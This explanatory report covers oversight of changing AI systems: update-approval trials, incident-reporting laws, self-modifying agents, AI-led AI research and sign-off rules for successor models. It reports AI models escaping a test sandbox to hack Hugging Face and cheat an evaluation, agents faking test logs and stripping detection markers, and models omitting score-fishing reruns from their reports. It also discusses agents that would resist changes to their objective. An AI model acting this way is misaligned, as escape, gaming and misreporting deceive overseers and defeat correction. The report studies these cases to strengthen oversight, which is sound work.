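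Afdideh and colleagues rejected a version if its sensitivity was below 0.65. They sent it for review if its sensitivity was below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723. A drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 led to conditional approval, and a score above 0.90 set off the alarm.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Hospital A | 0.723–0.753 | 0 | Approval |
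| 6 | Hospital B | 0.809 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, but contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approval, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.03 | Approval |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 1.00 | Rejection, with alarm |

The researchers designed the later rounds to produce each result, so the table shows that the rules work as intended, not that they would detect real problems. The version in round 8 was slightly less sensitive than the one in round 7, yet it went straight to approval. Without the alarm, the rules would have sent it for clinical review as well. Afdideh and colleagues reason that the case for replacing the current version is stronger if it is failing. That may be true, but an overseer might prefer that a person decide whether the replacement is better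 when both versions are in doubt.

A second test used real differences between the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the drift score ranked every batch from Hospital B above every batch from Hospital A, but it never reached the 0.30 threshold. It reached the threshold in 11% of Hospital B's batches with 200 patients and in all of them with 500. There were no false alarms in 100 same-hospital batches of any size. A hospital with 600 patients a month could therefore get a warning within a month, whereas it would need 21 months to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity.

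The warning comes early because it is based on changes in inputs, which may be harmless. When the sepsis model was retrained in round 6, its sensitivity rose from 0.753 to 0.809 and its specificity fell from 0.929 to 0.881, a trade-off some hospitals would welcome. AEGIS also has no direct test for concept drift.

The researchers then applied AEGIS to a model that outlines brain tumours, and scored its outlines from 0 to 1 by how well they overlapped with the correct ones. On the fixed test set, the model's score rose to 0.742 by round 7. The next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723, so AEGIS rejected them all. But on the incoming patients, scores had reached 0.931 by round 11. A fixed test set protects the kinds of patient it includes, but it can block a version that would be better for the patients a hospital now has. The maker needs to review the test set from time to time.

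Loosening the rule is also risky because it can allow bio-creep. With a tolerance of about 0.019, round 8 would have passed and become the new standard, and so would each version after it. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in five small steps.

Both trials replayed existing data instead of testing AEGIS in a hospital that was using it to care for patients. The sepsis model also used measurements from each patient's entire stay in intensive care, including some that a doctor would not have had in time.

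### Setting a threshold for the refund agent

The shop has an easier task because it sees refunds immediately. Under its schedule of changes, all refunds go to a person if they rise above 8% of orders, but the shop also has to decide the period over which to calculate that percentage.

Suppose the shop takes 225 orders a day and normally refunds 5% of them. If it checks the rate every day, chance alone will push refunds above 8% about seven times a year. If the true rate rises to 9%, the shop has only about a two in three chance of detecting the rise on any one day. If it counts over a week instead, false alarms almost disappear, and it will detect a rise to 9% about nine times in ten. But detection may then take up to a week longer, during which the agent might issue 63 extra refunds of up to £100 each. A shop that can't afford to lose £6,300 could add a daily limit, set at a higher rate,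 to stop a sudden surge.

### Finding the cause

The right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. Before altering anything, the operator should copy the logs, the memory and the current version of the system, because a rollback can destroy the evidence. The operator can then rerun the original test and compare recent inputs with older ones.

| Original test, rerun today | Recent inputs | Where to look first |
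|---|---|---|
| Different result | Similar or different | A change in the system, or instability |
| Same result | Different | New kinds of case, or a fault in the data feed |
| Same result | Similar | A change in the right answers, or in how people use the output |

Operators should check for data faults early because they are common and easy to fix. If a laboratory starts reporting a measurement in different units, the model may fail badly even though neither the patients nor the model has changed. The operator of a language model has to run each test case several times because the answers vary even when nothing has changed.

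Suppose the shop's refunds have risen to 9%, and staff rerun the 200 emails that demand unreasonable refunds. If the agent now grants many more of them, staff should look for a new note, procedure or model version. If it refuses as many as before, the extra refunds may be justified. A bad batch of shoes, for example, would also raise refunds, and making the agent stricter would then be the wrong response.

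When outcomes are slow to arrive, the operator can check whether versions of the system disagree. Afdideh and colleagues suggest keeping earlier versions running silently and investigating if the current one begins to disagree with them, especially about one group of patients. Disagreement might reveal tampering with the training data that leaves average accuracy intact. They have not yet tested the idea against realistic attacks.

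### Incident reports on frontier models

A frontier model does too many things for anyone to monitor it with a single measure such as sensitivity. Some American states have instead passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
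|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

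The New York deadline comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois deadline from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. California and New York are otherwise similar in that they require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

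The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. Under the text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
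3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

An incident in July 2026 was hard to fit to the definition. Two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A break-in of this kind does not injure anyone, and the damage was presumably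 far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest to covering the incident, but a developer could dispute whether the models had deceived it and how much the risk of catastrophe had grown.

The state therefore had to use other powers. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a model. The companies it applies to all have annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

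Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state does not have to publish anonymous summaries until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

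OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state in August to extend it by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct such as breaking into computers. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the concern that smaller competitors would struggle with the cost, and OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused expensive delays. Still, the proposal addresses a weakness, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

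On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing from training through deployment, and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law. California has also passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

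Illinois requires yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers, which could reveal problems that a developer failed to notice or chose not to report. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly audit as a compliance audit, and developers write the safety plans they must follow, so a developer with a weak plan might pass easily. A yearly audit would also come too late for most harmful updates.

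The Hugging Face case suggests it would be better to base reporting on what the system did, regardless of the damage. A rule could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside computer, including failed attempts. The shop could apply the same rule to its agent and investigate whenever the agent tries to use a tool it has no permission for.

### Restrict, roll back, suspend or reapprove

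Once the operator knows enough about a problem, it can choose among several responses. These are the options for the scan reader:

| Response | What happens | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The hospital stops using the reader on dense tissue, or adds a second radiologist | The hospital or the maker |
| Roll back | The maker restores the previous version | The maker, or the hospital if it controls the installation |
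| Suspend | Radiologists read every scan unaided | The hospital, the maker, or a regulator with the legal power |
| Reapprove | The maker submits new evidence, perhaps for a narrower use | The regulator, once the maker applies |

A restriction suits a fault that affects an identifiable group of cases, and a rollback suits one that arrived with an update. Suspension is for faults that are severe or that nobody understands, and reapproval is for a product that has changed too much since the regulator examined it.

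Suspension can also do harm. Suppose radiologists find 88% of cancers unaided and normally find 92% with the reader's help. At a hospital that sees 12 cancers a month, suspending a working reader for a month would add about half a missed cancer on average. If a fault lowers the combined figure to 90%, the hospital still does better with the reader than without it, and should keep using it while the maker works on a repair. If the figure falls to 85%, the hospital should switch it off. The hospital should compare the system with whatever would replace it, not with its past performance. The decision is simpler for an agent that might leak patients' files, because a few hours of slower work would do much less harm than one leak.

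How quickly a fault is dealt with also depends on who has the authority to stop the system. It makes sense to let several people stop it but only one restart it, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone. A radiologist on a night shift, for example, should be able to stop a system without waiting for a committee.

A rollback is often the quickest remedy, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update took about a day. But a rollback can fail, for example when the problem comes from new patients or a new scanner, because the old version may be just as unsafe. AEGIS calls this result rejection with an alarm, meaning that the new version is unfit for release and the current one is at risk. If the earlier version has the same weakness, the hospital has to restrict or suspend the AI reader instead.

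Rolling back the system may also fail to remove the fault. Tallam's agent kept much of its altered behaviour after its original instructions were restored, because its memory remained. If a system retrains every night on bad data, restoring yesterday's weights will fix the fault only until the next retraining, unless someone also removes the data. A rollback may even be impossible, if a supplier has withdrawn the model that the old version needs.

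Rolling the system back to an earlier version does not undo what it has already done. If the refund agent has sent one customer's address to another, the shop still has to tell both of them. The shop also needs people who can do the agent's work while it is offline. It could check this on a quiet Sunday by switching the agent off for two hours and counting how many emails the staff can answer.

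## Oversee agents that change themselves or build their successors

The shop's refund agent saves notes and procedures, but people still choose its model, its tools and its limits. An agent that rewrites its own code, or helps train the model that will replace it, may make dozens of changes a day. It may also choose what to change and how to test the changes. Its overseer has to decide which changes need approval first and who must give it.

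### Changes that come with a proof

The most cautious rule would let an agent change itself only after it has proved that the change helps. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such an agent in *Gödel Machines* (2003). One part of its program does the ordinary work and another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given, about its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its objective. The objective is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that

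expected reward if it switches to the new code now > expected reward if it keeps the old code and goes on searching

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting for one were worth more than rewriting now, the inequality would be false, and a machine with true axioms could not prove it. The machine therefore never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

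Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a machine to list leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to pass up some improvements because it can't prove they are improvements. The axioms about its surroundings are a bigger obstacle. To prove that a retrained scan reader will catch more cancers next year, the machine would need true statements about next year's patients and scanners, which nobody has. A proof also doesn't correct a bad objective. The maths tutor, whose objective is minutes of use, could correctly prove that it should serve only games.

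### When an agent would change its objective

An agent that can rewrite its code could also rewrite its objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would choose to do so. At each step, the paper's agent takes an ordinary action and picks the policy or objective it will have at the next step. Its choice depends on how it values the future.

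Suppose the tutor could replace "minutes of use" with an objective that scores every session as 60, whatever the pupil does. With nothing left to gain from holding pupils' attention, it would let sessions shrink from 30 minutes, the average for games, to 10. (The figures are invented.)

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Value of keeping the objective | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
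| Hedonistic | By whatever objective it will have then | 30 | 60 | Replace |
| Ignorant | By its present objective, but it doesn't foresee that the change will alter its behaviour | 30 | 30 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present objective, and it foresees its altered behaviour | 30 | 10 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent never changes itself in a way that is worse by its current objective. The proof assumes a perfectly rational agent that can work out the consequences of every change, which no existing agent can do. The agents in the misevolution experiments were closer to the ignorant type, since they saved notes and tools without considering how these would change their later behavior.

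This result is only partly reassuring for an overseer. A realistic agent would not choose to move away from a good objective. But if the company decided to replace minutes of use with test scores, the agent would count that correction as a loss too, and would have a reason to obstruct it. It would also protect whatever aim it had learned, which may not be the one its designers specified. An agent should therefore have no power to make or block changes to its objective.

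### What Rice's theorem rules out

If agents can't prove that their changes help, an overseer might still use a program to check each new version for harm. But a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no such checker can be right about every program.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever email a patient's file to a stranger. To see why, suppose one could. Take any program *P* that can't send email, and build a second program that runs *P* until it finishes and then emails a patient's file to a stranger. The second program leaks the file if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs share or all lack.

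However, an overseer can avoid having to judge every program by refusing any change that arrives without a proof of the property it requires. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, because each step either follows from the rules or doesn't. George Necula developed this idea for ordinary software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), where the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a safety policy and the recipient's computer checks the proof. The overseer will turn away some harmless programs because their suppliers found no proof. Like approval before release, this method puts the burden of proof on the supplier.

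The reply works only for properties that someone can state exactly. "Never issues a refund above £100" is one, and the shop can make it easy to prove by putting the limit in the payment system, where the agent can't change it. "Never grants an unreasonable refund" and "does not flatter users" are too vague to prove. An overseer can realistically demand proof of hard limits on what an agent can do, but has to rely on tests for most of its behaviour.

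### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that substitution openly in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement to prove that each change helps, because such a proof is impossible in most practical cases. Their system started with one simple coding agent. In each round it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own failures, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive with its test score.

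After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%, and the score on a second benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that generates several solutions and picks one. The archive also contributed, because it kept versions that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded these versions, some of which were ancestors of the best agent.

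Without proofs, the system had no guarantee that a higher score meant a better agent. Some agents wrote fake logs of tests they had not run, then treated the logs as evidence that their code worked. The researchers gave the system a new task of reducing such fabrications, which they detected using special markers in the agents' output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every version and its changes. The agent could not reach the benchmark itself, but it could edit code that handled part of the evidence for its score.

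In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a coding agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be, so they chose which agents to modify by how well their descendants did. Testing the current version of a self-modifying agent therefore tells whoever approves it little about the agents it will produce.

People still designed the loop in both systems, deciding how to select parents and which tests to run. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, found that this is usual. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chose its own tasks and built a library of skills, but its method of learning never changed. Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed loops stop working as agents improve or move to new tasks, and that agents should make more of the decisions about what and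 how to learn. They also want oversight to develop along with the agents. If they are right about the benefits, developers will have a reason to let agents control the loop, which is the part that an overseer can most easily examine and keep fixed.

Newer agents also move changes from one layer to another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes one system that revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. It describes another that trains a model to keep the behaviour it learned from specially optimised software, which the developers then remove. The second change moves from a layer people can read into the weights, which they can't.

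### How much AI research AI now does

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a fixed model. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system makes the next improvement, would be the end point of this trend.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's latest model as without AI, a figure Anthropic suspects is also too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had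 concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

Tests with a fixed goal are easier to interpret. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to suggest a next step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

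In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". At this level, the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure as 26%. It had been below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The index relies heavily on the system it is measuring, because Claude worked out how the tasks were being done and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

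OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks that involved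 inference, the running of trained models.

All these numbers come from companies measuring themselves. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in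 computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely and say where the redactions mattered. Another limitation is that the benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers.

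### A test of original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the part of AI R&D that benchmarks tend to miss. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new training method. The target was to match the gain from a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of that gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

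The models' reports are at least as relevant to oversight as their scores. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the score, and Fable 5's notes give the purpose of the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". But its final report gave these repeats no more than a brief mention, and Sol's report omitted them. This is the same multiple-testing problem as in the trials of updates, except that the AI is now the developer running the extra tests. If the same agent builds a successor and reports on it, the overseer needs a log of every run, kept independently of the agent.

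Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still failed to match it. But Epoch AI tried only one research problem, and its result is compatible with METR's, since agents that rarely have a good new idea can still help a company move much faster by writing code and running experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so a reassuring test result may soon be out of date.

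How much the whole process speeds up depends on the part that doesn't. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the job would go at most five times faster, because people would still be doing the remaining fifth. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. As AI takes over more of the work, a company gains more from cutting the part people do, including the checks.

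### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the approvals described so far start when somebody sells or releases a product, but a model that writes the training code for its successor may never leave the company. It can still do damage outside, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the attack, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

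Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that only a company's own staff use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, which seems to exclude these internal models. But recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a model used only for internal processes may count as placed on the market if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others, or if they affect people's rights. An internal model that writes most of the code for a laboratory's commercial model would probably meet the first condition.

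The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. The company could argue that these exemptions cover everything an internal research model does, or that a model running in California for Californian staff has no connection with the EU market. Until a regulator or court decides, a developer can't safely assume either answer.

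California's SB 53 is more direct. It requires a large developer's published safety framework to cover the risk of catastrophe from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of how it assessed that risk, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. New York requires the same framework. Under both laws, the developer writes the framework and assesses the risk itself. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to agree before the developer uses a new model to help develop the next one.

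### Who signs off which change

Proposals to fill this gap differ mainly in who must approve a change. In Shajari's scheme, most changes require current evidence instead of a person's approval. The person or organisation responsible for an agent sets a ceiling on what it may do. Below that ceiling, the agent has only as much authority as valid and applicable evidence supports. It does not automatically keep that authority if it or its surroundings change in a way that affects the evidence. For example, a trading agent might lose the right to trade alone during a market crisis because its tests assumed a calm market. It can regain that right when new evidence supports it.

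For the refund agent, the scheme would make permission to issue refunds depend on the results on the 200 test emails. When the agent saves a new refund procedure, those results no longer apply to it, so it can only draft refunds for staff to send until someone reruns the test. This suits an agent that changes often, since nobody has to consider each change. But somebody has to specify beforehand which evidence depends on which part of the agent, and the experiments on memory showed how easily people overlook such links. Shajari has tested the scheme only in simulated trading and does not claim that it prevents harmful behaviour in general.

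In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose adding human approval at selected points. Under their proposal, staff sort the actions they expect the AI to take into risk tiers before a research project starts. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. Changes that are harder to reverse, such as changes to the next model's training process or to the tests it will face, need a written case and a person's approval. Creating or promoting a successor always needs a person's approval. Automatic monitors can freeze the work, but only a member of an independent outside panel can restart it, so the company can't overrule a freeze. The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board.

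The tiers are meant to save human attention, which is already scarce. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further checks, and about 50 reach a person, according to IT之家. If people had to sign off on every change, their approval would soon become meaningless. The risk with tiers is that a dangerous change may look routine, like the new workflow that made a coding agent far more willing to write malicious code. Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on paper against five imagined incidents, based on behaviour AI systems had shown in experiments, and judged that it would have stopped three before they took effect.

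Nobody could approve a successor during a moratorium. Ginns and colleagues consider a moratorium the obvious response, but think it would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed and others could verify that they had stopped. They don't expect such an agreement. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. It thinks that one company stopping alone would mainly put a different company in front. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, but pauses would be hard to verify no matter who made it.

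| Change | Shajari | Ginns and colleagues | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine experiment or code edit | No signature while the evidence still applies | No signature if it is in a routine tier | Depends on what the agreement covers |
| New training process, or new tests for the next model | New evidence, or the agent's authority shrinks | A person, on a written case | Probably banned |
| Successor model | New evidence, under a ceiling that people set | A person, every time | Banned |
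| Restart after a stop | Restored evidence | A member of the outside panel | Whoever the agreement names |

The first two proposals could be combined, so that an agent's daily changes depend on evidence and people decide on its successors. The people deciding on successors will face more pressure as development gets faster. If a new model takes 120 days to build, a 30-day review makes each generation 25% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, the same review makes each generation four times as long. The company therefore gains most from skipping the review when its models are changing fastest, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the company make the decision.

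A pause, or a move to stricter sign-off, also needs a trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Anthropic's experience suggests that a trigger will be hard to apply. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the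 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Suppose the agreed trigger were a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's interval for the speedup at Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. A rule that requires action only once the evidence shows a doubling would not yet apply, but a rule that requires action unless a doubling can be ruled out already would. An agreement that gives only the number leaves the choice between these rules to whoever interprets the data, which at present is the developer.

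## Deal with the practical obstacles

METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic and still could not establish whether the company's pace of progress had doubled. Most overseers get far less time and access. They also have to enforce vague definitions, recruit from a very small pool of experts, and keep track of systems that several parties in different countries can change.

### What counts as self-improvement

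A vague definition mainly weakens approval, because a developer who can argue that the rule doesn't cover its work never has to apply. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes a bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a ban would apply to engineers who use a coding agent to improve their training software, or only if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results.

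A strict definition of recursive self-improvement is too easy to escape. Ginns and colleagues define it as an AI system proposing, making, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. A company could avoid that definition by having an engineer click "accept" on every change. Anthropic's research would already fall outside it, since Claude does none of the measured work with full autonomy.

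A ban on particular acts is easier to enforce. Khanna's bill would also bar models from changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. An inspector can tell from a log whether a model edited its shutdown control. The ban on changing core objectives is harder to enforce, because nobody can reliably determine what objectives a large model has learned.

Another bill would measure self-improvement instead of banning it. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of work done without human review. Lawmakers would not have to define which self-improvement to ban, but the figures would come from the developers, and evaluators could request them only under the developers'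 testing agreements with the government.

### What counts as a new model

The EU's AI Act does not specify how much someone must modify a general-purpose model to create a new one, but the European Commission has issued guidelines, which the law firm Orrick summarises in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than 3,000 times the computing power needed for a fine-tuning run of 10²² operations. Computing power is a poor guide to the danger of a modification, because a small change can matter a great deal. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) describes the safeguards on openly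 released models as relatively easy to remove.

The original developer never reaches a threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that everything the developer later does to the model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle. This suits continuous oversight because the developer's duties continue, but no update automatically triggers a new examination.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is partly circular, because someone has to consider the risk to know whether the change requires a risk assessment. The definition may also miss retraining that alters a model's behaviour while its deployment stays the same, as happened with the update that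 made GPT-4o flatter users. The bill would cover the retrained version if it counted as a "new" model, but it doesn't define "new".

A regulator would have 180 days to write criteria, and could borrow from medicine by combining a list of specific changes with a measured difference on a fixed set of tests. The bill's size threshold, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, is harder to fix because the regulator could raise it but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous.

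### Access, trade secrets and privacy

Poor access weakens both approval and monitoring. Before release, an examiner without training records can't look for ambiguous data. After release, an overseer without logs learns only what becomes public. Outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies grant access voluntarily.

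In Europe, access no longer depends entirely on developers' voluntary cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the most advanced models and access to them. It can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the delay to the rules for high-risk systems did not affect these powers.

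*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and concludes that auditors need deep, secure access to them because published information isn't enough. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would withstand deception. It also finds that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

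METR did see such information at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of it from the published report. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the stated reason was that the evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that evaluators work inside frontier companies and publish their findings. Under his proposal, a company could remove proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

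Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports two critics' objections to redaction. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks reserving a right to redact defeats the purpose. The law professor Lilian Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets redacted. Chiodo also warns that even a million documents are useless if auditors can't question the staff.

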